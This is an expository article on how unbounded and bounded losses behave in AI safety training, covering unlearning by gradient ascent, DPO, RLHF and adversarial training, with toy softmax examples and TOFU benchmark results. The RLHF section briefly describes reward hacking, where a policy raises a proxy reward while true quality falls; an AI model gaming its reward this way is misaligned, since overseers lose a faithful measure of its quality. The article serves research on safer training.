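# Unbounded and Bounded Objectives in AI Safety Training

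## How safety training turns a goal into a number

In machine learning, an objective is a formula that measures a model's performance as a single number, and training repeatedly adjusts the model to improve that number. When lower is better, the number is usually called a loss. Some losses have a floor, a finite value they cannot go below. For example, the squared error of a weather forecast cannot fall below zero. Other losses have no floor, so however low the number is, some further change to the model would lower it. These are unbounded objectives, and several methods for making AI models safer rely on them.

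Developers state safety goals in words, such as that a model should not repeat a patient's name or should refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen. Training requires a quantity that rises or falls with the goal, and the most readily available quantities in a language model are probabilities and their logarithms. Often the quantity can keep changing after the goal has been met. A model that gives the patient's name a one-in-a-billion chance has, for practical purposes, stopped saying it, but the logarithm of that probability can keep falling without limit.

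### From logits to a loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, its last layer produces one real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the example size in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), that makes 32,000 logits at each position. Logits can be negative or very large, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

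$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The results are all positive and add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, since only the differences between logits count. It is also worth noticing that no finite set of logits gives any token a probability of exactly zero. For that, the token's logit would have to sink infinitely far below the others.

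The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. Over a few hundred tokens the product becomes very small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is called the text's log-likelihood, and for the three-token answer it is about −4.6.

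Ordinary training raises the log-likelihood of text that people have written. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follows most of the literature in flipping the sign, so that training lowers a loss. In next-token prediction, this negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss. At each position the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss reaches its minimum of 0 when $p$ is 1. It rises to 0.69 at a probability of one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million, and *BLADE* (2026) notes in an analysis of unlearning losses that it goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero.

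The lack of an upper bound causes no problem in ordinary training, which lowers $-\log p$ towards its minimum of zero. To train a model *not* to produce some text, the obvious method is to flip the sign again and minimize $\log p$, so that the loss falls as the text becomes less likely. This new loss has a maximum of zero and no lower bound.

### What one gradient step does

The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter of the model (the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them). Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

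$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L.$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small number of training examples, and training takes many steps.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the correct one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses this gradient throughout an analysis of how single training steps change a model.

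A toy model has a vocabulary of three names. Given the prompt "The patient's name is", its logits are 2 for Anna, 1 for Maria and 0 for John. One training step makes Anna less likely by raising the cross-entropy loss for her name. For simplicity, the step acts directly on the logits, with a learning rate of 1. The gradient of the loss is −0.335 for Anna's logit, 0.245 for Maria's and 0.090 for John's. The step adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, because the aim is to raise the loss, and the logits become 1.665, 1.245 and 0.090. The last column of the table shows a step against John from the same starting logits.

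| Token | Starting logit | Starting probability | After a step against Anna | After a step against John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0.665 | 0.537 | 0.788 |
| Maria | 1 | 0.245 | 0.352 | 0.190 |
| John | 0 | 0.090 | 0.111 | 0.022 |

Anna's probability falls by 0.129. The three probabilities must still add up to one, so the other two names gain 0.129 between them. Maria, already the likelier of the two, gains 0.108 of that. The loss has no term for what the model should say instead of Anna, so the softmax distributes the freed probability according to the current logits.

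The step against "John", which was already unlikely, also lowers the probability of "Maria", and all the probability that both lose goes to "Anna". Ren proves that such a step always lowers the probability of the unwanted token and always raises that of the most likely remaining token. Other likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, especially when the model is already confident. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing facts in a model, describes the same problem with the opposite operation. Using cross-entropy to raise the probability of a new fact does not control how the probabilities of everything else change.

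In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so a training step that makes "Anna" less likely in one sentence also shifts the predictions in others. In Ren's analysis, the size of this side effect depends partly on how similar the model's gradients are for the two inputs.

Developers therefore need a measure of how far a model has drifted overall, and the most common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and an old one $Q$ it is

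$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number. The step against Anna produces a small KL divergence from the starting distribution, about 0.036.

### Four kinds of safety training

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model already trained on it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) motivates unlearning with the risk that a model might leak personal details, reproduce copyrighted books or help someone develop a biological weapon. The forget set contains the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains data on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Unlearning doesn't have to target every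 token of a text in the forget set. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) marks the targeted tokens as "forget positions", which in a question-and-answer pair might cover only the answer.

One unlearning method is right by definition, namely to throw the model away and train a new one on the retain set only. For a large model this usually costs too much. Developers instead fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further, on a loss that *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives as a forget term plus a weighted retain term. With the simplest choice for each, it reads

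$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log p(y \mid x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[-\log p(y \mid x)],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the text that follows it, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data set and $\lambda$ the weight. Training on this forget term goes by the name of gradient ascent, because it climbs the ordinary prediction loss, and the term can fall without limit. The retrained model that serves as the ideal does nothing so extreme. It would give the forgotten text some low but finite log-probability, as any softmax model must, so the forget term can keep on improving long after the model has passed the point the developers were aiming for.

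Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has picked one answer over the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without any separate model to score them. It compares the model with a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. For the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ it computes a margin,

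$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)},$$

in which $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the two models. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The sigmoid $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss does have a floor, at zero. It is the margin inside it that has no limit, and since the loss only approaches zero as the margin goes to infinity, widening the gap always helps a little. A fall in the rejected answer widens it just as well as a rise in the chosen one.

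Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same sort of pairs in two stages. The first stage trains a reward model, typically a language model with a new output layer that gives each answer a single score. In the second stage, the language model under training, now called the policy, writes answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise their scores. The usual reward model assumes that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r$ is the score. As Lambert points out, the scores are unbounded and only the differences between them are meaningful. A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of 4 to 98 per cent and a lead of 8 to 99.97 per cent. Because the algorithm rewards the policy according to the score rather than this probability, increasing the lead from 4 to 8 adds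 twice as much reward as increasing it from 2 to 4, for a far smaller change in predicted preference.

Training maximises this objective, so what may be missing is a ceiling:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second part is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs move away from those of the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. The penalty does not cap the score, which is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy rises while true quality falls or stays flat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this failure at length.

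Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner loop, the attacker, holds the model fixed and searches for the change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that raises the model's loss the most. The outer loop, the defender, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on those altered inputs. The set $S$ restricts which changes the attacker can make, for instance to changes in an image too slight for a person to see, but it sets no fixed upper limit on the defender's loss.

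*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) adapts adversarial training to language models and changes the attacker's goal. The attacker slightly alters the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, to make a particular harmful answer more likely. The defender then trains the model on two terms. A "toward" term raises the log-probability of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't do that"), and an "away" term lowers the log-probability of the harmful answer. The toward term has a floor because a refusal's probability can't exceed 1. As in unlearning, the away term is the logarithm of an unwanted text's probability, which can fall forever unless a limit is added.

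A developer can easily limit the quantity in any of these cases by switching a term off once it passes some threshold or replacing it with a function that levels off. Either may be worth doing just to keep a training run from collapsing. It is harder to say whether the limit also changes what the model learns. If it only prevents collapse, training on the unbounded objective with a smaller learning rate, and stopping at the right moment, should produce much the same model. If it does more, the difference should be visible in the finished model, for example in whether Anna's name comes back after a little further training.

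## What makes an objective unbounded, and how to tell whether a bound matters

Researchers call a loss bounded for at least four different reasons. The loss may have a floor. It may have a finite minimiser, which is a setting of the model's parameters at which the loss reaches its lowest value. Its gradient may fade as training nears the goal, which makes the loss saturating. Or its gradient may have a maximum size, so that no single example can cause an enormous training step. A loss with a finite minimiser always has a floor. Otherwise, a loss can easily have one of these properties without another, and a fix that adds one often leaves another missing.

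### One unwanted token under four losses

This example reuses the patient's name from the toy model. Let $p$ be the probability of "Anna", and treat every other token as a single alternative whose logit stays at zero, so that $p = \sigma(z)$ for Anna's logit $z$. Four losses can push $p$ down: $\log p$ (the gradient ascent loss), $-\log(1-p)$ (the unlikelihood loss), the squared distance of $\log p$ from a target of −5, and $\log p$ with a cut-off at −5, below which the term switches off. A log-probability of −5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0067, or roughly 1 in 150.

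The gradient on the logit $z$ measures how sensitive each loss is to the logit. By the chain rule, it is the slope of the loss with respect to $p$ times $p(1-p)$, the rate at which $p$ changes with $z$.

| Loss | Gradient on the logit | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| $(\log p + 5)^2$ | $2(\log p + 5)(1-p)$ | 4.31 | 0.78 | −8.42 |
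| $\max(\log p, -5)$ | $1-p$, then 0 below the cut-off | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |

Training lowers a logit when its gradient is positive. With the squared loss, the gradient is −8.42, so training raises the logit of a token that has become too rare.

The unlearning literature describes the gradient in the top row in two ways. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the gradient of $\log p$ with a factor of $1/p$, which grows as the token becomes rarer. When they ran gradient ascent on the language model Llama-2-7B, this factor passed $10^{17}$ at around step 30, and they hold it mainly responsible for the damage to the model. *BLADE* likewise attributes "arbitrarily large gradients" to gradient ascent. But $1/p$ is the slope with respect to the probability, and a very small probability barely changes when its logit changes, so the two effects cancel and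 leave the $1-p$ in the table. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same slope in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. As the token becomes rarer, this slope approaches 1, so gradient ascent keeps pushing on the logit at a nearly constant rate. Steps in the model's parameters can still be large, because their gradient also depends on how strongly they affect the logits.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position they kept the ordinary loss on the correct next token and added $-\log(1-p)$ for every other token that had already appeared in the context. They trained on Wikipedia articles and had the model continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. The share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44 to 28 per cent, compared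 with less than 1 per cent in human text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 25.6 to 26.9. A further 1,500 updates, about half of them penalising repeats in the model's own continuations, reduced the share to 6 per cent. Unlike plain gradient ascent, this training always included a term for what the model should write instead.

### How the four properties come apart

The next table adds an artificial loss, $-\log(1-\log p)$, and the loss of UNDIAL, an unlearning method that trains the model to match a fixed copy of its own predictions in which the unwanted token has a lower logit.

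| Loss | Floor | Finite minimiser | Gradient fades near the goal | Gradient on the logit has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | No | No | No | Yes |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $(\log p + 5)^2$ | 0 | $p \approx 0.0067$ | Yes | No |
| $\max(\log p, -5)$ | −5 | Any $p$ below 0.0067 | No, it stops abruptly | Yes |
| $-\log(1-\log p)$ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| UNDIAL | Yes | The copy's value of $p$ | Yes | Yes |

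The unlikelihood loss has a floor but no finite minimiser, because it is zero only when $p$ is zero, and no finite logit makes $p$ zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied the same behaviour in logistic regression, a simple classifier, on data that it can separate perfectly. The loss tends to zero but no finite weights bring it to zero, so the weights grow forever. They grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks. The toy token behaves the same way. Starting from $p = 0.5$ with a learning rate of 1, a thousand steps on the unlikelihood loss bring $p$ to about 0.001, whereas a thousand steps on $\log p$ bring the log-probability to about −1,000.

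The squared loss has a single best value of $p$, but its gradient grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. With the same learning rate, one step from $p = 0.0001$ would raise the probability to 0.31. IPO, a preference-training method, uses a squared loss of this form.

With the cut-off, the push is still 0.993 just above the threshold but zero below it. *BLADE* puts its cut-off on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. Once the entropy at a position reaches a set fraction of its maximum, that position contributes no gradient. Some versions of adversarial training put a cut-off on the "away" term.

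A loss can fall without limit even as its gradient shrinks to zero. For $-\log(1-\log p)$, which has no floor, the gradient on the token's logit is 0.18 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.10 at $p = 0.0001$. It also matters where the gradient fades. Yin and colleagues call a forgetting loss "token-saturating" if its gradient on the unwanted token's logit vanishes as the token's probability goes to zero. Unlikelihood fits that definition, and NPO, a forgetting loss with a floor, also fit it in the runs they examined. UNDIAL does not, because its gradient is $p - q$, where $q$ is the probability the copy gives the token. This gradient vanishes at $p = q$, and training raises the token's probability if it is below $q$.

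### Clipping, weight limits, early stopping and opposing terms

Developers have other ways to control an unbounded loss, and papers sometimes describe their effects as if they were bounds on the loss. The most common is gradient clipping, in which the training program checks the gradient's overall length and, if it exceeds a threshold, shortens the gradient to that threshold without changing its direction. Clipping prevents sudden jumps and would control the squared loss above, but it doesn't prevent a steady push in the wrong direction.

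Wang and colleagues tested unlearning in two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. In every run, they clipped gradients to a length of 1 and added a KL penalty on data that the model should retain. When the forget set was 5 or 10 per cent of the data, gradient ascent reduced model utility, a combined score for the abilities the model should keep, to zero on both models. They also tried multiplying each token's term by a power of the token's probability, so that the term had less effect as the probability fell. With this version, utility at 5 per cent was 0.51 for Phi-1.5 and 0.64 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.52 and 0.63 before unlearning. Both methods used the same clipping and penalty, so clipping can't account for the difference.

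Clipping can bound the loss if it is applied at a different point in the calculation. *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon, 2020) examines whether clipping protects a classifier from mislabelled training examples, on which the ordinary loss $-\log p$ can grow very large. It proves that the losses corresponding to standard clipping do not protect the classifier, but that clipping only the part of the gradient that comes from the logarithm does. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability makes the loss nearly constant past a threshold.

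For the toy token, suppose we cap the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ at 10. Below $p = 0.1$, the loss then becomes the straight line $10p - \log 10 - 1$, which has a floor of about −3.3. The push on the logit at $p = 0.01$ drops from 0.99 to 0.099. A programmer could reasonably describe this change as gradient clipping, but it creates a new, saturating loss.

Limiting the model's weights or outputs can also create a floor, provided the limit bounds the final logits. If a model with 32,000 tokens keeps every logit between −10 and 10, no token's log-probability can go below about −30. Limiting only the intermediate layers is not enough, because the last layer can scale up its input, as *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) points out. Wang and colleagues saw evidence consistent with this under gradient ascent, where the influence of most layers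 faded late in training but the output layer's did not. They suspect that the output layer was rescaling the logits to lower the loss further. *BLADE* trains only low-rank adapters, small added matrices that amount to about 0.2 per cent of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. This restricts the directions in which the model can move but not how far it can go, since the entries of the adapters can still grow.

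Early stopping leaves the loss unchanged and ends training before much harm occurs. In the 60-step runs of Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent could do more good than harm up to about step 20, and most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. But a single stopping time has to suit every example. Suppose two unwanted tokens have separate logits, one memorised at $p = 0.993$ and the other at $p = 0.12$, and training minimises $\log p$ with a learning rate of 1. The memorised token needs about 160 steps to reach a log-probability of −5 ($p = 0.0067$), because its gradient $1-p$ starts close to zero. By then the other token's log-probability is near −160. A cut-off at −5 would have switched off the second token's loss term after four steps and left the first to continue. The contrast will be less stark in a real model, where tokens share parameters, but a cut-off still in effect gives each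 token its own stopping time.

An opposing term works differently again. It can bring an unbounded term to rest without putting a floor under it. Suppose Anna's logit also matters in a sentence from the retain set where "Anna" is the right answer, and that this second context adds 3 to it. Her probability there is $q = \sigma(z+3)$, and the combined loss is

$$\log p - \lambda \log q.$$

The forget term pushes the logit down with force $1-p$, and the retain term pushes it up with force $\lambda(1-q)$. With $\lambda = 2$, training settles where the two forces balance, at $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.53$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the upward force is always weaker, so both probabilities go to zero and the model loses the name everywhere.

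Replacing $\log p$ with the unlikelihood loss makes the downward force $p$, which fades as the logit falls, while the upward force grows towards $\lambda$. The two forces therefore balance for any positive $\lambda$, and for $\lambda = 0.5$ they do so at $p = 0.13$ and $q = 0.75$. Forgetting is weaker than it was with the unbounded term at $\lambda = 2$.

Yin and colleagues make the general version of this argument about GradDiff, which is gradient ascent plus a retain term. Because the push to forget stays close to full strength, the loss doesn't ensure a balance unless the retain term eventually outweighs it. They ran GradDiff on Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, the answers to be forgotten stayed more likely than in a model trained without the forget set. In the largest, they fell below that level, and the model's general abilities also collapsed.

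### Three tests of whether a bound matters

Three questions help to tell whether a bound changes what a model learns or only prevents collapse.

Algebra can show, without an experiment, whether a bound changes which models are optimal. On a single token it may not, because $\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$ both fall whenever $p$ falls and so rank any two models in the same order. Averaging over several tokens can reverse the order. Suppose model A gives two unwanted tokens probabilities of 0.3 and $10^{-10}$, while model B gives each of them 0.01. The average of $\log p$ is lower for A, but the average of $-\log(1-p)$ is lower for B.

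| Average loss | Model A | Model B | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | −12.1 | −4.6 | A |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | 0.18 | 0.01 | B |
| $\max(\log p, -5)$ | −3.1 | −4.6 | B |

Model A still produces one of the unwanted tokens nearly a third of the time, but under $\log p$, extreme suppression of the other token makes up for that. A floor limits how much suppressing any one token can improve the score, which changes the goal itself.

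Comparing optima can miss what happens in practice, because two losses with the same optima can still yield different models. A run of 60 steps may end far from any optimum, and there may be many optima. The cut-off loss, for example, is at its minimum for every $p$ below 0.0067, including the extremely small probabilities that gradient ascent produces. In the classification problem that Soudry and colleagues studied, infinitely many directions lead to zero loss, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) also notes, and gradient descent selects one of them. Soudry and colleagues add that a different training algorithm, such as Adam, changes which one is selected.

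One way to test whether a bound matters is to compare the bounded run with the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) of a well-tuned unbounded run. Beating the final, ruined model from gradient ascent proves little. The unbounded run needs an equally careful search over learning rates, retain weights and stopping times, and the comparison should hold retained ability constant. Wang and colleagues tuned their methods with a procedure that does this by blending the weights of the unlearned model with those of the original until retained performance returns to a set level, then comparing how much each model has forgotten. They describe their own weighted version of gradient ascent as working like early stopping, which makes it an obvious candidate for this test. In their analysis, NPO also tends to put more weight on examples whose removal does little harm elsewhere,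 an effect that a single stopping time could not reproduce.

The result depends heavily on the measure of forgetting. TOFU's forget quality score compares a model's outputs with those of a model trained without the forget set. With 5 per cent of the data to forget, the Llama-2-7B model that gradient ascent had ruined scored −12.4, which is better than the −16.3 of the weighted version, whose utility was intact. Even when the two objectives tie on this test, the bounded one can have a practical advantage. If the unbounded run passes through a good checkpoint for only a few steps, a developer without a reliable measure of forgetting may never find it, whereas a bounded run might stay near that point for hundreds of steps.

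One way to tell whether a bound matters is to compare the two models on measures that training did not target. Both might give "Anna" a probability of 0.001 after the training prompt, but only one might answer "Anna" when a user asks for the name in other words. A relearning test goes further by fine-tuning the model on a little of the forgotten data and measuring how much of the rest returns. Yin and colleagues used 20 examples from the forget set and scored the model's answers to the remaining questions by their overlap with the original answers.

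General damage can look like thorough forgetting, since a model that can no longer answer anything may also recover nothing after relearning. Yin and colleagues took models from 14 unlearning methods and trained them further with an added forget term whose gradient does not fade once a token becomes unlikely. For RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, the overlap after relearning fell from 0.47 to 0.03, but the resulting model's utility was 0.000. A relearning score therefore needs to be read alongside a utility score. Finding no difference is also weak evidence, because a stronger attack or another set of prompts might reveal one.

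Even a clear difference may have a cause other than the bound. *BLADE* combines its cut-off with low-rank adapters, a constraint on the retain loss, extra training steps that repair retained knowledge, and an automatic stopping rule. If a model trained this way resists relearning better than one trained by gradient ascent, any of these five components could be the reason. Isolating the effect of the cut-off requires a run with everything else held fixed.

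## Pushing the probability of unwanted text down without limit

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest way to make a language model forget, and most bounded unlearning losses were first developed to fix its problems. It maximises the prediction loss on the forget set. The usual reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues give it, is that the original model was trained to minimise this loss on the forget and retain sets together, so maximising it on the forget set should roughly undo that set's share of the training.

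Gradient ascent would exactly retrace training if the model had trained only on the forget set, in infinitely small steps, and ascent climbed the same loss in equally small steps. Real training mixes the forget set with other data, so the forget set's gradient accounts for only part of the path the parameters took. Even in the ideal case, nothing marks the starting point, so ascent continues past it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that gradient ascent starts a new path rather than inverting the original training.

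### Why ascent does not slow down

Zhang and colleagues explain the problem with a linear softmax classifier, which multiplies an input vector $x$ by one weight vector $\theta_k$ per class to get that class's logit. For a forget example with label $y$, the gradients of $\log p_y$ are

$$\nabla_{\theta_y} = (1-p_y)\,x, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_k} = -p_k\,x \quad (k \neq y).$$

Each step subtracts $\eta$ times these gradients, so the label's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_y)\|x\|^2$ and every other logit rises by $\eta\, p_k\|x\|^2$. As $p_y$ nears zero, the first gradient approaches $x$ rather than zero, so the weights and the label's logit keep changing at a steady rate.

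The toy model with three patient names shows the same thing. With an input of length 1 and a learning rate of 1, repeated steps against "Anna" give these values:

| Steps | Probability of Anna | Its logarithm | Gradient on Anna's logit | Probability of Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.335 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.350 | −1.05 | 0.650 | 0.521 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | −5.03 | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| 10 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | −14.9 | 1.000 | 0.9997 |
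| 20 | $7 \times 10^{-16}$ | −34.9 | 1.000 | above 0.9999 |

After five steps, the probability of "Anna" is almost zero. From the tenth step on, each step lowers its log-probability by 2, because Anna's logit falls by 1 and Maria's rises by 1.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem for a two-class logistic model. They assume that there are no more forget examples than weights and that the examples' input vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Under gradient ascent, the change in the model's logits on the forget set then grows in proportion to the number of steps. (Under NPO, their alternative, it grows only like the logarithm.)

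*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to multilayer perceptrons, the plain feedforward networks that also make up part of every layer of a language model. It first proves that if ascent drives the cross-entropy loss to infinity, the logits must also go to infinity, because finite logits always give a finite loss. A theorem then shows that if the inputs to the last layer stay bounded, its weights must grow without limit, and otherwise the gradient of those weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps. Another theorem shows that the instability also reaches earlier layers.

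These results assume that the loss goes to infinity, and they cover only ascent without a retain term. They also describe the limit of endless training, while a real run may last a few dozen steps. In experiments on language models, Garg and colleagues saw weights grow excessively even with a retain term. The growth was far greater in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. To limit it, they keep the unbounded loss but pass the small matrices added to the feedforward layers through a bounded function, such as a sine.

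### The collapse on TOFU

Most of the evidence on language models comes from TOFU, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, so that no model could have learned about them elsewhere. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). The benchmark is still in use, for instance in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026).

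TOFU scores forgetting with a truth ratio. For a question $q$, it compares five false answers $\hat{a}$ with a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the true one:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents correct for the answers' lengths in tokens. A low ratio indicates knowledge of the answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two distributions. Wang and colleagues report the logarithm of this p-value, so their scores are negative. Passing the test is weaker evidence on the smallest forget set, because a test on only 40 questions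 can miss a real difference.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. Three measure answer quality on the retained authors, three on real authors and three on facts about the world. One low score can pull this mean far down. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a utility of 0.08, where an ordinary average would be 0.71. A utility near zero therefore doesn't establish that the model has lost all its abilities, so it helps to look at the text the model produces.

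Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat in 2024, with 32 question–answer pairs per step. When they trained the model to forget 1 per cent of the data, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. At 5 and 10 per cent, it peaked below 0.05 and then fell to nearly zero. In the 5 per cent runs, utility fell quickly to zero and the model wrote gibberish. They called this catastrophic collapse. Forget quality fell because it measures similarity to the retrained model. A model that assigns the true answer a far lower probability than the false ones is as easy to tell apart from the retrained model as one that has not forgotten the true answer.

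Later work confirms the collapse on newer models. Yin and colleagues found that utility under gradient ascent collapsed within tens of steps on Llama-3, while the gap in log-probability between the right token and the most likely other token fell towards minus infinity. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) compared converged models with retrained ones on small image classifiers. The two methods without a retain term, including gradient ascent, ended at a KL divergence of 0.7 to 3 from the retrained model, compared with at most 0.00001 for methods with one, in tests that kept the forget weight small.

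Not every gradient ascent run collapses. In a TOFU comparison in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B left utility at 0.633, almost exactly where it began, but forget quality was 0.014. The model's answers on the forget set had a word overlap of 0.49 with the originals, compared with 0.99 before unlearning and 0.41 for the retrained model. The run seems to have ended before the model collapsed, but also before it had forgotten enough.

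### What the model should do instead

Besides causing collapse, the loss doesn't control which tokens gain the probability that the unwanted text loses. In the toy example, the probability of "Maria" rose from 0.245 to 0.954 in five steps. This is little improvement, because the model now confidently gives the wrong patient's name. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that ascent can raise the loss either by lowering the unwanted token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, and neither has a limit. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a partial remedy, which adds safe answers to the training so that part of each update makes those answers more likely.

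Lowering the probability of unwanted text at all can be a mistake. Unlearning tries to match a model retrained without the forget set, but that model need not have a high loss on the forget set. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing-targets problem. In a plainer account of the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a sentence from Harry Potter, "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A model that had never read the book might predict this sentence quite well from other English prose. Pushing its probability towards zero damages the model's ordinary English without bringing it any closer to a model that never read the book.

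A retrained model has never seen the forgotten examples, so if they were chosen at random, its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on a test set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probability of the two differing by at least $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ for $n$ forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 5 percentage points or more has a probability below 1.4 per cent. If a retrained classifier gets 93 per cent of new images right, it should also get about 93 per cent of the forgotten ones right, so an unlearning method that drives this figure to zero has overshot badly.

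Where the retrained model's loss is higher, it is higher by a specific amount that differs from one example to the next. Georgiev and colleagues call this the target value. They tracked a model's outputs on individual images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, during training with SCRUB, a method that also raises the loss on forgotten data. The outputs came close to the retrained model's at different times for different images, and for many images they then moved away again.

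They then supplied the missing targets by training the model to match the retrained model's logits, under a squared error, on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Images that reached their targets generally stayed there, and the procedure needed less than 5 per cent of the computing that retraining takes. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, but it is not a practical method by itself, because it needs outputs from the retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Georgiev and colleagues replaced those outputs with predictions from data attribution, which estimates how a model's outputs would change if its training data did, and the results were nearly as good. Their most accurate predictions required training thousands of small models beforehand, which is infeasible for a large language model, and an approximation that needed much less computing worked less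 well.

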